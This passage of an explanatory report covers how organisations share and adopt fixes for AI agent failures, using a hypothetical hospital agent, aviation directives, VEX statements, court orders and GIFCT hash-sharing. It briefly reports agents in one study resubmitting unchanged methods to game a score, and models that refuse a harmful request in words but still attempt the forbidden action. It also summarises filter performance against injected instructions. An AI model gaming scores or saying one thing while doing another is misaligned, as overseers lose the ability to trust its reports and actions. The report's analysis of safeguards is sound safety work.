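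Companies have to disclose what matters to investors, and most of these incidents may not have met that test, so the result doesn't mean that companies broke the law. Chincholikar and Chawla also didn't search press releases or company websites, so some of the 300 remaining incidents may be public elsewhere. More than half of the sample involved Alphabet or Meta, but when they removed the five companies with the most incidents, 92.5% of the other companies' incidents still had no traceable disclosure.

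The count of 7 could be as low as 5, because a second person who coded a sample of the incidents disagreed with the original label for all three in the legal-consequence group. The count could also be higher. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the 300 incidents and found no missed disclosures, but by the same arithmetic as D's test, the miss rate could still be up to about 7%. Only 20 of those 40 came from the large group with general language, so the limit for that group alone is about 14%, or nearly 40 incidents. The 2.3% figure is therefore uncertain, though traceable disclosure would still be rare even at that limit.

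Allmendinger and colleagues asked an easier question about a larger sample of 1,901 incidents. They checked whether the company's filings had ever mentioned that type of risk, either before the incident or in the next filing. For half of the incidents, the filings had not. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, but Alphabet's filings mentioned no such risk before or after. Across the sample, companies had disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or democratic processes.

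The undisclosed share also depends on how finely one sorts the risks. It fell from half to 42% when Allmendinger and colleagues used 7 broad categories instead of the 24 types, and to 26% when they accepted any mention of harm from AI.

Companies reported fewer than 2% of these incidents, and they choose what to include in filings by its importance to investors. Filings would therefore make a poor second list for estimating how many incidents are missing. The incident at G could be serious for the patient and still be far too small for D to mention to any shareholders it has.

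## Deciding whether to adopt another organisation's fix

D now offers its address check to every hospital that uses the agent. Pooled reports can show C that the failure occurs in more than one hospital, but C has to find out for itself whether the check will work with its own network and forms, and whether it will block work C needs done. C stays responsible for the result, whoever wrote the fix.

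### The recipient's procedure

1. Check that the fault can occur. C compares D's scope statement with its own version of the agent, the tasks it sets and the permissions it grants.
2. Reproduce the fault safely. C runs the agent on an isolated copy of its system, with a fictional patient and replicas of the live forms. A single clean run doesn't rule the fault out.
3. Test the fix. C runs the same cases with and without it, then a sample of ordinary work. It writes down beforehand how many wrong blocks it would accept.
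4. Obtain any approval that C's own regulator requires.
5. Deploy in stages. At first the check only records what it would have blocked. C then turns on blocking in one department, and later everywhere. It keeps the old configuration ready.
6. Record the decision with its reasons, and tell D the result, even if C refused the fix or the test failed.

| Step | Who does the work | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
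| Can the fault occur? | C's IT staff, with facts from D | C |
| Reproduction | C's IT staff; D may supply a test copy | C, within its contract with D |
| Testing | IT staff and the people who use the agent | C, by the limits it set beforehand |
| Approval | C's compliance officer, or D for a regulated product | C's regulator, if the law gives it a say |
| Deployment | C's IT staff | C; a named person can reverse it at any hour |
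| Report to the sender | C | C decides what to disclose; D decides whether to change the fix |

D supplies facts and software throughout. It can withdraw an unsafe version, and its contract may let it stop supporting customers who refuse an update, but it can't decide whether C has met C's legal duties.

As with D's retrained agent, a test without failures is weak evidence that a fix works if the failure is rare. If the agent fails in 1% of runs, C has an 82% chance of seeing no failures in 20 runs with a useless fix. C can test a check outside the model much faster, by sending forbidden requests straight to it instead of waiting for the agent to make one.

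Testing a fix on ordinary work matters as much as testing it on the fault it addresses. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes guardrails that a system learned from past failures of coding agents. In 300 test runs, reviewers counted 129 in which the guardrails improved safety and 32 in which they did harm. In seven of those 32, the guardrails caused the agent to take an abnormal action. Some harmless work also went unfinished in 55 runs, and the main remaining problem was that agents gave up too early after being blocked.

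The approval step will often be short for an administrative agent. US law doesn't count hospital administrative support software as a medical device, so C probably doesn't need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the agent also recommended treatment, the change might need review, and D, as the manufacturer, would normally have to apply. The FDA lets makers of AI devices get specified future changes approved in advance, which would help D issue a fix quickly.

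### Who decides in aviation

Aviation has the clearest rules on the recipient's authority to decide whether to adopt a fix. Under Annex 8 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, the state responsible for an aircraft's design must send safety instructions to the states that have aircraft of that type on their registers. Each of those states then adopts the instruction directly, or assesses it and takes appropriate action. The United Nations' civil aviation agency, ICAO (2011), cites Annex 8 in an airworthiness circular for the principle that the state of registry determines an aircraft's continuing airworthiness.

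This division follows from what each state can do. The state of design can question the manufacturer and examine its data, while the state of registry knows its own fleet and has legal power over the owners. The state of registry usually exercises that power by issuing an airworthiness directive, which forbids anyone to fly an affected aircraft without complying with the directive.

A recent case shows how a directive passes from one regulator to another. In 2025 an Airbus A320 pitched down without a command from its pilots and briefly lost height. Airbus suspected a malfunction in the elevator aileron computer, which helps control the aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which acts for EU member states in such matters, issued a directive in response. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2025), dated 28 November, required airlines to replace or modify the computer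 before an affected aircraft's next flight. It allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place that could do the work. It also forbade airlines to reinstall the suspect version.

The FAA sent its own emergency directive to US owners and operators the same day. It published the text in January as FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026). The FAA did not repeat Airbus's investigation, but it made several decisions of its own:

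- It found that the unsafe condition was likely to exist or develop on other aircraft of the same design.
- It adopted EASA's instructions by reference, so US operators had to follow the European document.
- It left out one model, the A320-215, because it doesn't certificate that model.
- It made four exceptions. Two adapted the effective date and the wording of the deadline. Another tied the list of affected aircraft to a particular revision of Airbus's instructions, and the last put the passenger-free flights under US permit rules.

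The directive covered 2,007 US aircraft, of which about 550 might need work, at an estimated labour cost of $255 each. The FAA invited comments until 19 February 2026, nearly three months after it had issued the directive. An ordinary directive takes much longer. EASA issued one on jamming doors in March 2025, and the FAA proposed a US version in July and published the final rule in the Federal Register in January 2026.

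Nearly all the technical content in the A320 case was European, but a US airline had to comply because the FAA ordered it to. With D's agent, no authority has to pass D's warning to other governments, and none in California has to respond, so C receives the fix as an offer from a supplier.

### When regulators disagreed about the 737 MAX

The power to decide separately is most valuable when the state of design is slow or wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the United States, the state of design, did.

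| Authority | Grounded | Allowed to return | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 | Approved design changes, retrained pilots and clear conclusions from the accident investigations |
| EU | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 | The US changes; pilots may also silence a false stall warning, and may not use the autopilot for certain high-precision landings until further notice |
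| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 | New software, changes to the wiring and simulator training for pilots |

On 12 March the FAA still said that its review showed no systemic performance problem. It changed position the next day, after new satellite data suggested that the two aircraft had followed similar flight paths. China had already ordered a temporary halt on less evidence, because two nearly new aircraft of the same type had crashed soon after take-off within five months.

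No other MAX crashed in those two days, so the earlier groundings probably saved no lives, but nobody could have known that in advance. EASA's independence had a more visible effect on the aircraft's return to service. The agency ran its own test flights, examined systems beyond MCAS and added two safeguards.

The independent decisions also meant that airlines had to follow different procedures in different regions and that fleets stood idle for longer. China issued its directive more than a year after the FAA's, and Chinese airlines didn't carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023. By December 2021 the aircraft had flown passengers elsewhere for about a year without a repeat of the MCAS failure, so it is hard to see what the last months of waiting achieved. China and the United States were also in a trade dispute, and outsiders couldn't tell how much it influenced the timing.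 A regulator that departs from the state of design's decision should publish its reasons and say what evidence would change its mind.

### How software makers declare what is affected

A software company may use thousands of components written by others, and new flaws in them come to light every week. The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) lets the company tell its customers, in a form that computers can read, whether a flaw matters in its product. CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) defines four statuses:

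- "Not affected" means that customers don't have to do anything. The author must explain why.
- "Affected" means that the author recommends action, and must include a statement about it.
- "Fixed" means that the listed product contains a fix.
- "Under investigation" means that the author doesn't know yet and expects to update the statement.

VEX has no default status, so a customer can't assume a product is unaffected just because no statement mentions it. Someone other than the supplier may write a VEX statement. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) explains five standard reasons for declaring a product not affected. The table adds what each reason might mean for D's agent.

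| Reason | Example in software | Equivalent for D's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Component not present | The product has no Java code, so a flaw in the Java tool Log4j can't affect it | The hospital's agent has no web browser |
| Vulnerable code not present | The flaw arrived in a later version of the component | The hospital runs an older version without the behaviour |
| Vulnerable code not in execute path | The product never calls the faulty function | The hospital uses the agent only to summarise letters |
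| Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary | An attacker can't reach the flaw because the necessary ports are closed | None: the agent at G failed without an attacker |
| Inline mitigations already exist | A built-in firewall, which users can't change, blocks access | D builds in an address check that customers can't turn off |

The last reason doesn't cover C's filter, even though the filter blocked the one known attempt. CISA reserves that reason for protections that are built into the product, that users can't configure or disable, and that completely prevent exploitation by known methods. C's staff can change its network filter, so the accurate status for the agent at C is "affected", with the filter as a recommended measure.

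Recipients may reject a VEX statement, and CISA notes that a protection that works in one product may not work in another. VEX statements also cover only known flaws. They still suit ordinary software well, because a faulty function is either in the program or not. An AI agent's failure depends partly on chance, so an AI version of "not affected" should include how many runs its author tested, under which conditions, and the highest failure rate consistent with the result.

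### Which AI fixes carry over

Researchers have tested several kinds of fix on models, languages and tasks other than the original ones. Their results suggest that a fix is hardest to transfer when it depends on the inner workings of one model.

Some fixes adjust a model's internal signals while it runs. Researchers compare the signals that precede safe and unsafe responses, find a direction that separates the two, and push the signals towards the safe side. According to *Turning the Spell Around* (2025), researchers can transfer a direction unaltered only between models with the same internal dimensions. Two Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had matching dimensions, and each became safer with the other's direction. Researchers can also translate a direction between models of different sizes. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI companies should have to release small versions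 of their models, cites an experiment by Oozeer and colleagues in which translated directions usually came within 5–10% of directions made for the larger model.

A later test on agents gave less consistent results. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) used 108 scenarios in which a user asks for something harmful, such as screening out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods, and recorded the actions that models proposed without carrying them out. A direction drawn from five languages cut unsafe proposals in Arabic by 21.95 percentage points in one Llama model, although the team had used no Arabic to derive or tune it. The team also translated directions from small models to three larger ones in the same families. Unsafe proposals fell by 7.65 points in one and 35.15 in another, but the team found no usable setting for the third, a Qwen model. The results also varied with the AI model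 that judged the answers. The team checked ordinary abilities only in English, so side effects in Arabic remain unknown.

A fix can also make a model less useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) tests a method that steers models away from flat refusals and towards safe alternatives. On a Mistral model, the method clearly improved responses to one set of harmful requests but barely improved responses to another, and the model became noticeably worse at maths.

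Training fixes look more promising. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods against ten kinds of failure, including misuse of personal information. Each method had to improve results on several safety tests at once without clearly damaging general abilities. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. A method tuned on only one test didn't generalise.

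In those experiments the team transferred a recipe, and had to repeat the training and testing for each larger model. They measured general abilities only in maths, college-level knowledge and following instructions, and warn that mitigating one failure can worsen another. Recipients should also ask how many attempts it took to get a good result. The agents produced 1,601 methods, and the team caught some agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance.

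Written instructions are the easiest fix to copy but among the least dependable. *Mind the GAP* (2026) compares six models in six regulated fields and finds that they often refuse a harmful request in words but attempt the forbidden action anyway. Changing the standing instructions shifted the results by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. An instruction that restrains D's agent may therefore be much less effective if D switches to a different model. Controls outside the models reduced information leaks, but the models attempted forbidden actions just as often. C should expect attempts to continue with D's check in place, and should keep counting those it blocks.

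*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence for an address check. It reports tests of ordinary program code that examines each action before an agent can carry it out. Without the code, agents handling airline bookings broke the rules in 52% of tasks with the model GPT-4o and 20% with the later GPT-5. A medical-records agent broke them in 23% of 300 tasks. With the code, violations fell to zero, because the code rejects every action that breaks one of its rules. The medical agent also completed 67% of its tasks, up from 59%, possibly because the error messages identified what to correct.

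The zero covers only rules that code can check. In the medical test, these made up 34 of the 57 relevant requirements, and an AI model had written the requirements. The models are also old now, and newer ones may break fewer rules on their own. But D's check doesn't depend on which model the agent uses or why the agent tries to reach an address, so it should carry over to C much better than a change to the model would. The list of addresses should carry over less well, because C deals with different authorities than G.

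Another outside control, in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), worked with all six models tested but helped less. It raised accuracy by 2.8 to 7.7 points, depending on the model. It corrected 19.9% of failures, with false positives in 0.5% of cases.

Filters that use an AI model to recognise bad actions carry over less reliably than fixed rules. In tests reported in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), one such filter, Llama Guard 3, caught 85% of one set of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of acceptable actions. On attacks that hide instructions in an agent's data, it caught only 54% and wrongly blocked 10% of acceptable actions. *AgentDoG* (2026) attributes such weakness partly to training on short chats, and reports that one chat filter caught fewer than 10% of the unsafe cases in agents' logs. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that a filter can improve at judging whole logs while getting worse at judging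 single actions. C needs a filter that can judge single actions, because a verdict on the whole log comes after the record has left.

*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) describes a filter that improved after training on failures discovered in agents, including on a separate test with different kinds of cases. The evidence is preliminary, but it suggests that D's finding could be useful to C as training data even if D's filter were not.

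### The same filter in two hospitals

A filter can also perform identically in two places and still be useful in only one of them. Suppose it catches 95% of bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If p is the share of actions that are bad, the share of alerts that are right is

0.95p / (0.95p + 0.01(1 − p))

The table applies this to 40,000 actions in each of two hospitals.

| | 1 action in 50 is bad | 1 action in 2,000 is bad |
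|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 800 | 20 |
| Bad actions caught | 760 | 19 |
| Bad actions missed | 40 | 1 |
| Good actions wrongly flagged | 392 | 400 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 66% | 4.5% |

In the second hospital, staff would have to read 419 alerts to find 19 real problems, and they might well stop reading. The filter would have to flag only about 1 good action in 4,000 for its alerts to be right as often as in the first hospital. If the filter blocks actions by itself, it stops 19 bad tasks and about 400 good ones. That may still be worthwhile if a bad action exposes a patient and a wrong block takes someone two minutes to fix, but the hospital has to judge that with its own numbers, and a sender that reports only "95% caught" hasn't given it enough information to do so.

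### Automatic adoption or local review

An emergency may not leave time for local review. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Many English hospitals still hadn't protected their computers by 12 May, when the WannaCry malware used the flaw to spread and disrupted about a third of the country's hospital trusts. Automatic installation of the patch would probably have spared many of them.

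Automatic adoption can also spread a mistake to every adopter at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals. Some customers had chosen to delay new versions of the software, but that setting didn't apply to this kind of update. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, but by then many computers needed repair by hand. SAFE's planned catalogue of machine-readable policies would make it as easy to distribute a bad fix quickly as a good one.

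C also becomes less accountable if it installs whatever D sends. Its staff may be unable to explain to a patient or an inspector why the agent blocked a particular report, and D would be making decisions about C's work without being bound by C's duties. This seems a stronger objection than the risk of shared error, which staged deployment can reduce.

A reasonable compromise is for C to authorise a narrow class of automatic changes in advance and review every other change locally. These automatic changes should only restrict what the agent can do, C should be able to reverse them within minutes, and D should tell C about each one immediately. C also needs staff who can do the agent's work by hand, because if the agent suddenly stops, C may miss a legal deadline for a report.

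C can also adopt a fix temporarily, before it has finished testing, and set an expiry date. Someone then has to review the evidence again, so an emergency measure doesn't become permanent by neglect. But if a protective check simply expires, the hazard returns. Protections can lapse even when few people oppose them, as happened when Congress let the 2015 cyber-sharing Act expire. If nobody renews the check, C should therefore have the agent stop filling in forms until somebody decides whether to renew it.

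### Hospital C's decision on the address check

C runs the same version of the agent as G on the same task, and its agent has already tried to submit to a live form, so the fault can occur at C. C might still ask why it needs D's check when its own filter stopped the attempt.

Suppose C's filter serves the whole hospital. It has to allow the state health department's reporting site, because staff send compulsory reports there. The blocked attempt went to a different site, but C's filter would let the agent submit a record to the state's live site during a practice task. D's check would stop this, because it approves addresses for each task separately.

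C builds replicas of the sites and runs the agent 100 times with a fictional patient and a broken practice form. The agent tries to submit a live form in 12 runs, and C's filter lets three of the submissions through. In another 100 runs with D's check, the agent makes 14 attempts and none gets through. C's staff also send forbidden requests directly to the check, including some through redirects and numeric addresses, and it stops them all.

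In the tests of ordinary work, the check blocks every compulsory report that C files through the agent, because D's sample list was written for G and contains only German authorities. C writes its own list and tests again with 500 ordinary tasks. The check wrongly blocks six of them because one authority receives attachments at a second address. C adds that address and repeats the test, and this time the check wrongly blocks nothing.

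C adopts the check with its own list, for form-filling tasks only. Its compliance officer confirms that the list covers every authority the agent must report to, and that the change needs no regulator's approval. For the first week, the check only records what it would block. C then turns on blocking in the admissions office, and two weeks later in the rest of the hospital. The adoption ends on 31 March 2027 unless the head of IT security renews it, and C will repeat the tests if D changes the model before then. C keeps its network filter. Staff still review outgoing forms, because neither the check nor the filter would detect the wrong patient's record going to an approved address.

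C's decision doesn't cover G's ban on sending named patient data, which needs a separate assessment. C tells D that the check stopped all 14 attempts, that the German list would have blocked compulsory reports, and that one site needed a second address. D can pass the last two points to its other American customers without naming C.

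## Keeping a legal prohibition within its scope

Hospital C has adopted D's address check but still has to decide what to do about G's rule that the agent may not send named patient data to any authority. Testing can't settle this because the rule is a prohibition. C needs to know who issued it and whether it applies to a hospital in California.

### How a local rule becomes a universal one

A prohibition can lose its limits without anyone intending to remove them. G's rule might spread like this:

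1. G writes in its incident record that its own policy forbids its agent to send named patient data to any authority.
2. D tells its customers that a hospital has stopped its agent from sending named patient data to authorities.
3. A consultant who reads D's message adds "never let an agent send named patient data to an authority" to a checklist for hospitals.
4. A software company turns the checklist into a filter, or trains a model on examples of agents refusing such requests.

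By the third step, readers can't tell a hospital's policy from a statute. After the fourth, users may not know a rule exists. A hospital that discovers the filter can switch it off, but it can't switch off something a model learned in training. The developer may have to retrain the model.

De-identification makes this worse if the editor deletes the issuer's name without replacing it. Replacing the name with "the internal policy of one hospital in the EU" protects G's identity reasonably well and lets C know that the rule isn't a law.

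### What a record of a prohibition should contain

The table compares the consultant's version of G's rule with a complete record.

| Field | The consultant's checklist | A complete record |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Sending named patient data to an authority | The same |
| Whom it binds | Missing | G's administrative agent and the staff who configure it |
| Authority | Missing | G's management, by internal policy; no statute requires the rule |
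| Territory | Missing | G's sites in Germany |
| Context | Missing | Any task that staff give the agent |
| Exceptions | "Never" | Staff may still send reports themselves; tests may use fictional patients |
| Start and expiry | Missing | From the week after the incident until 30 June 2027, unless management renews it |
| Finding that would matter without the rule | Missing | The agent mistook a live site for a practice one after the practice form failed |

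C should read the last field first, because it may need to act on the finding even though G's rule doesn't bind C. The finding also remains useful if G repeals the rule.

If the authority is a law, the record needs the exact provision and the date someone checked it, because laws change. For example, the California Department of Public Health's *Reportable Disease Changes* (2024) proposed amendments to the state's disease-reporting rules in December 2024, and the department revised its published list in June 2025. A filter built on an older list could block a report that has since become compulsory.

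### Disease reports in California and Germany

California law requires the kind of message that G's rule forbids. The state regulation set out in the California Department of Public Health's *Reportable Diseases and Conditions* requires doctors, nurses and other health care providers to report known and suspected cases of listed diseases to the local health officer for the place where the patient lives. Whoever runs a hospital must set up procedures to make sure this happens.

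Providers must report measles, cholera or botulism immediately by telephone, tuberculosis within one working day, and Lyme disease within seven days. Failure to report is a misdemeanour.

Such reports identify the patient. The County of Monterey's *Public Health Reporting Guidelines*, for example, list the patient's name, address, and age or date of birth among the contents of a laboratory report. HIPAA allows hospitals to disclose this information for public health purposes.

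C's staff send some compulsory reports through D's agent. If C copied G's rule, the agent would stop sending them. The duty to report falls on people, so C could still comply by having staff file every report by hand. But if nobody noticed that the reports had stopped, C would break the law and patients could suffer. Vaccination after exposure to measles works best within 72 hours, so if a report isn't sent, someone may miss the chance of protection.

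Germany's Infection Protection Act (*Gesetz zur Verhütung und Bekämpfung von Infektionskrankheiten beim Menschen*) also requires named reports of suspected and confirmed cases of diseases such as measles, cholera and diphtheria, and of deaths from them. G's rule is therefore lawful only as a restriction on its agent, and only if staff file those reports another way. A German hospital that applied the consultant's version to everyone who works there would break the law.

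The two countries' reporting duties overlap but don't match. *Melde- und benachrichtigungspflichtige Krankheiten und Krankheitserreger* (2025), an overview by the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute, lists Lyme disease under the rules of individual states such as Berlin, whereas California requires reports statewide. The German Act also has separate sections on reports with and without names, according to the contents list published by the federal justice ministry (Bundesministerium der Justiz). Germany collects HIV reports without the patient's name, but California requires the name. Applying one filter to all HIV reports would therefore either make the Californian ones incomplete by removing names or expose patients in Germany by requiring them.

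C can use the finding without adopting G's rule. During practice tasks, C could give the agent only fictional patient records and no access to any live site. For compulsory reports, C can rely on the address check and staff review it already has. These measures address what went wrong at G and still allow the reports that California requires.

### The EU's ban on inferring emotions

Within a single country, a prohibition can also apply in some settings but not others. Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has forbidden companies to sell or use AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. For a large company, the fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

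Suppose a supplier offers G a tool that infers emotions from people's voices. G is not allowed to use it to check whether nurses sound cheerful enough. But a therapist at G might be allowed to use a similar tool to treat a patient, if the tool meets the other rules for health data and medical products.

Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, the ban stops a call centre from tracking its employees' anger in this way, but not its customers'. The guidelines interpret the medical exception narrowly, so the ban still covers a tool that looks for burnout among staff. The Act doesn't treat pain or fatigue as emotions, so the ban doesn't cover a system that detects fatigue in pilots.

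A report that says only "emotion recognition is illegal in the EU" could lead G to remove a useful medical tool. If the report says "medical uses are allowed", G might start monitoring nurses for burnout. Recipients need the wording of the exception, examples of uses it does and doesn't cover, and a reminder that a use outside this ban may still break data-protection or employment law.

### Court orders with worldwide effect

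A prohibition normally applies within the territory of the state that issued it. Courts have sometimes considered whether internet companies must apply one worldwide, and summaries of those rulings often leave out their limits.

#### Google v CNIL

People in the EU can ask search engines to remove certain links from the results for their name. In 2015 CNIL, the French data protection authority, told Google to remove such links from every version of its search engine. Google removed them only from the versions for EU countries. It later offered to hide them from anyone searching in the country where the person lived, but CNIL decided this was not enough and fined Google €100,000.

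In *Google v CNIL*, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2019) held that EU law requires Google to remove links from the versions of its search engine for all member states, but not from every version worldwide. Google must also prevent, or at least seriously discourage, people searching in the EU from reaching the links. One reason the court didn't require worldwide removal was that many other countries either don't recognise the right to have links removed or balance privacy and freedom of information differently.

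But the CJEU added that EU law doesn't prohibit worldwide removal. A national authority may order it where appropriate, after weighing those interests by its own country's standards. In March 2020 France's highest administrative court cancelled the fine, because no French statute provided for such an order and CNIL hadn't weighed the interests.

#### Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook

Nine days after *Google v CNIL*, the same court ruled on a Facebook comment about the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek. Austrian courts had found the comment illegal. According to the press release on the judgment, CJEU's *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019), EU law doesn't prevent a national court from ordering a host to remove identical comments, and in certain circumstances equivalent ones. Nor does it prevent the order from applying worldwide, within the framework of international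 law. The operative wording in *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland Limited* limits "equivalent" to content the host can recognise without making its own independent assessment.

The ruling therefore permits worldwide orders but doesn't require them. The European Audiovisual Observatory explains that the EU directive in question set no territorial limit, and reports criticism that "equivalent" content is a vague concept. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, an authority's order against illegal content should now reach no further than is strictly necessary to achieve its purpose.

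#### Equustek

Equustek, a Canadian company, sued Datalink for violating its intellectual property. Datalink ignored court orders, left British Columbia and kept selling its device from an unknown location. Conflict of Laws' *Worldwide Removal Order Upheld Against Google* reports that in 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order against Google by seven votes to two. The order required Google, which wasn't a party to the lawsuit, to remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide. According to the law firm Gowling WLG's summary of the principle, a Canadian court may restrain conduct anywhere if that is necessary to make its injunction effective.

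Google then went to a federal court in California, where Equustek didn't defend the case. The law firm Deeth Williams Wall reports that in November 2017 the court held the Canadian order unlawful and unenforceable in the United States. The court made its own injunction permanent that December, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *Google Inc.'s Fight Against a Worldwide Injunction*.

Google asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to cancel or change the order. In April 2018, the judge refused in *Equustek Solutions Inc. v. Jack*. The American ruling hadn't shown that obeying the order would force Google to break American law, because no American law required Google to list Datalink's websites. The Canadian order therefore remained in force even though American courts wouldn't enforce it.

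#### eSafety Commissioner v X Corp

In April 2024 an attacker stabbed a bishop during a sermon in a Sydney church, and an 11-second video of the attack spread online. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, told X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove 65 posts containing it. X blocked the posts for users with Australian internet addresses. People in Australia could still view them through virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, so the Commissioner wanted X to hide the posts from everyone.

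The Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024) refused to extend a temporary injunction that required X to block posts worldwide. The judge accepted that the law aimed to protect everyone physically in Australia, including people who use VPNs. But he concluded that "all reasonable steps" didn't include worldwide blocking, because that would let the Commissioner decide what people in other countries could see, which is ordinarily a matter for their own governments. Experts on US law agreed that an American court wouldn't enforce such an injunction.

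This was an urgent preliminary decision about one statute, so it doesn't establish that Australian courts can never make worldwide orders. The injunction lasted only from 22 April to 13 May. Anyone who had copied it into a filter without an expiry date would have kept applying it after it ended.

The Commissioner later dropped the Federal Court case (eSafety, 2024). X had also challenged the notice before a tribunal, and that case ended on 11 October 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert. eSafety (2024) said that both parties had agreed to the tribunal's orders and that it preferred to await a government review of the law. The dispute thus ended without a final ruling on the notice.

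#### The same video in Britain

Limiting an order to one country can leave people elsewhere exposed to the danger that prompted it. In July 2024 a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, England. The Southport Inquiry, which published its first volume in April 2026, found that he had searched X for the Sydney video minutes before leaving home for the attack, and had probably watched it.

Nobody can say whether he would have acted differently without the video. He had been preoccupied with extreme violence for years, he often used VPNs, and other platforms had also carried the footage. The Southport Inquiry found that X had not acted unlawfully, but called its refusal to prohibit posts showing the stabbing itself "deeply regrettable". The Inquiry decided not to recommend a new power to force platforms to remove such content, partly because Parliament had already debated whether adults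 should be able to see it.

Meta and TikTok told the British government that they had removed the video from their services. The Australian judge had said that X could readily justify doing the same. Platforms outside Australia could therefore reject the Commissioner's claim to worldwide authority and still decide, on the evidence, that the video of the stabbing was too dangerous to show.

### The shared database of terrorist content

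Platforms have long shared warnings about content while leaving each recipient to decide how to act on them. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, runs a database of hashes of terrorist images and videos. Each hash is a string of digits that a program calculates from a file to identify it. Members can check new uploads against the hashes without exchanging the files themselves.

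The hashes of patient numbers described earlier change completely if someone alters one digit. Platforms often need a fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone compresses a picture or changes it slightly. PDQ, a method that Meta published in 2019, works in these steps:

1. The program turns the picture into a small greyscale version.
2. It measures 256 features of the pattern of light and dark.
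3. It writes 1 for each feature above the median and 0 for the rest.
4. It counts how many of the 256 digits differ from those of a known picture. A difference of 31 or fewer usually counts as a match.

If the digits of two unrelated pictures were independent coin tosses, about 128 would differ, with a standard deviation of 8. A difference of 31 would be about 12 standard deviations below that average. Real pictures are less random, especially very plain ones, but chance matches should still be rare. A wrong entry in the database is a more serious problem, because the program will find every copy of the wrongly listed picture.

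Members label their entries, and can mark content as coming from a group on the UN Security Council's sanctions list, glorifying an attack, containing graphic violence against defenceless people, or giving instructions. A match doesn't oblige another member to remove anything, because members have different rules and answer to different laws. The hash can't distinguish a terrorist's post from a news report or a human-rights archive that uses the same picture, so somebody has to look at the context.

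The argument for sharing is strongest when copies spread quickly. After the Christchurch mosque shootings in 2019, Facebook said it had removed about 1.5 million copies of the attacker's video in 24 hours, more than 1.2 million of them at upload. Human reviewers alone could hardly have kept up with that volume. Facebook also shared hashes of more than 800 visually distinct versions.

Platforms also appear to remove material that people need. In 2020 Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 links to social media content in its own reports and found that 619, or 11%, no longer worked. Some of the lost material may have been evidence of war crimes. Human Rights Watch couldn't always tell who had removed the content or why, so the figure isn't an error rate for GIFCT's database.

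Meta's own matching system provides a clearer example. Meta wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of forbidden images, and the system then removed copies of it. In 2022 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, reported that 215 people had appealed and that 98% of the appeals had succeeded. The 98% figure isn't a general error rate either, because users chose whether to appeal, but the case shows how one mistaken entry can affect hundreds of users.

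Critics also object that outsiders can't inspect GIFCT's database properly, because a list of hashes doesn't show which pictures it covers. The legal scholar evelyn douek has called such arrangements "content cartels", since one company's judgement can become the default for many. A small platform without reviewers is especially likely to remove every match automatically, even though it is formally free to decide for itself.

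An exchange for AI incidents should copy GIFCT's labels and add the issuer, territory, exceptions and expiry date to each entry. Members should be able to dispute an entry, and if it is corrected, the exchange should tell everyone who used it. Independent auditors need access to a sample of the original material, or nobody outside the membership can estimate how often the entries are wrong.

### Applying the strictest rule everywhere

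A company may want to avoid this work by applying the strictest rule in any country to every customer. It could then maintain one product, train its staff once and avoid guessing where users are. A small developer may not be able to afford lawyers in 30 countries, and a cautious default can prevent harm while it gets advice.

The policy works when the rules differ only in degree. If one authority requires notice within 72 hours and another within 15 business days, a company that notifies both within 72 hours meets both deadlines. It still has to check what each notice must contain.

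It fails when the rules require different things.

| Rules | Strictest common rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Notice within 72 hours in one place and 15 business days in another | 72 hours for both | Works, if each authority gets the notice it requires |
| HIV reports with names in California and without names in Germany | None | Either choice breaks one set of rules |
| A ban on inferring emotions at work in the EU, with medical and safety exceptions | Ban the technology everywhere | Avoids this breach, but blocks lawful medical tools |
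| One country forbids criticism of its government | Remove such criticism everywhere | Exports that country's censorship |

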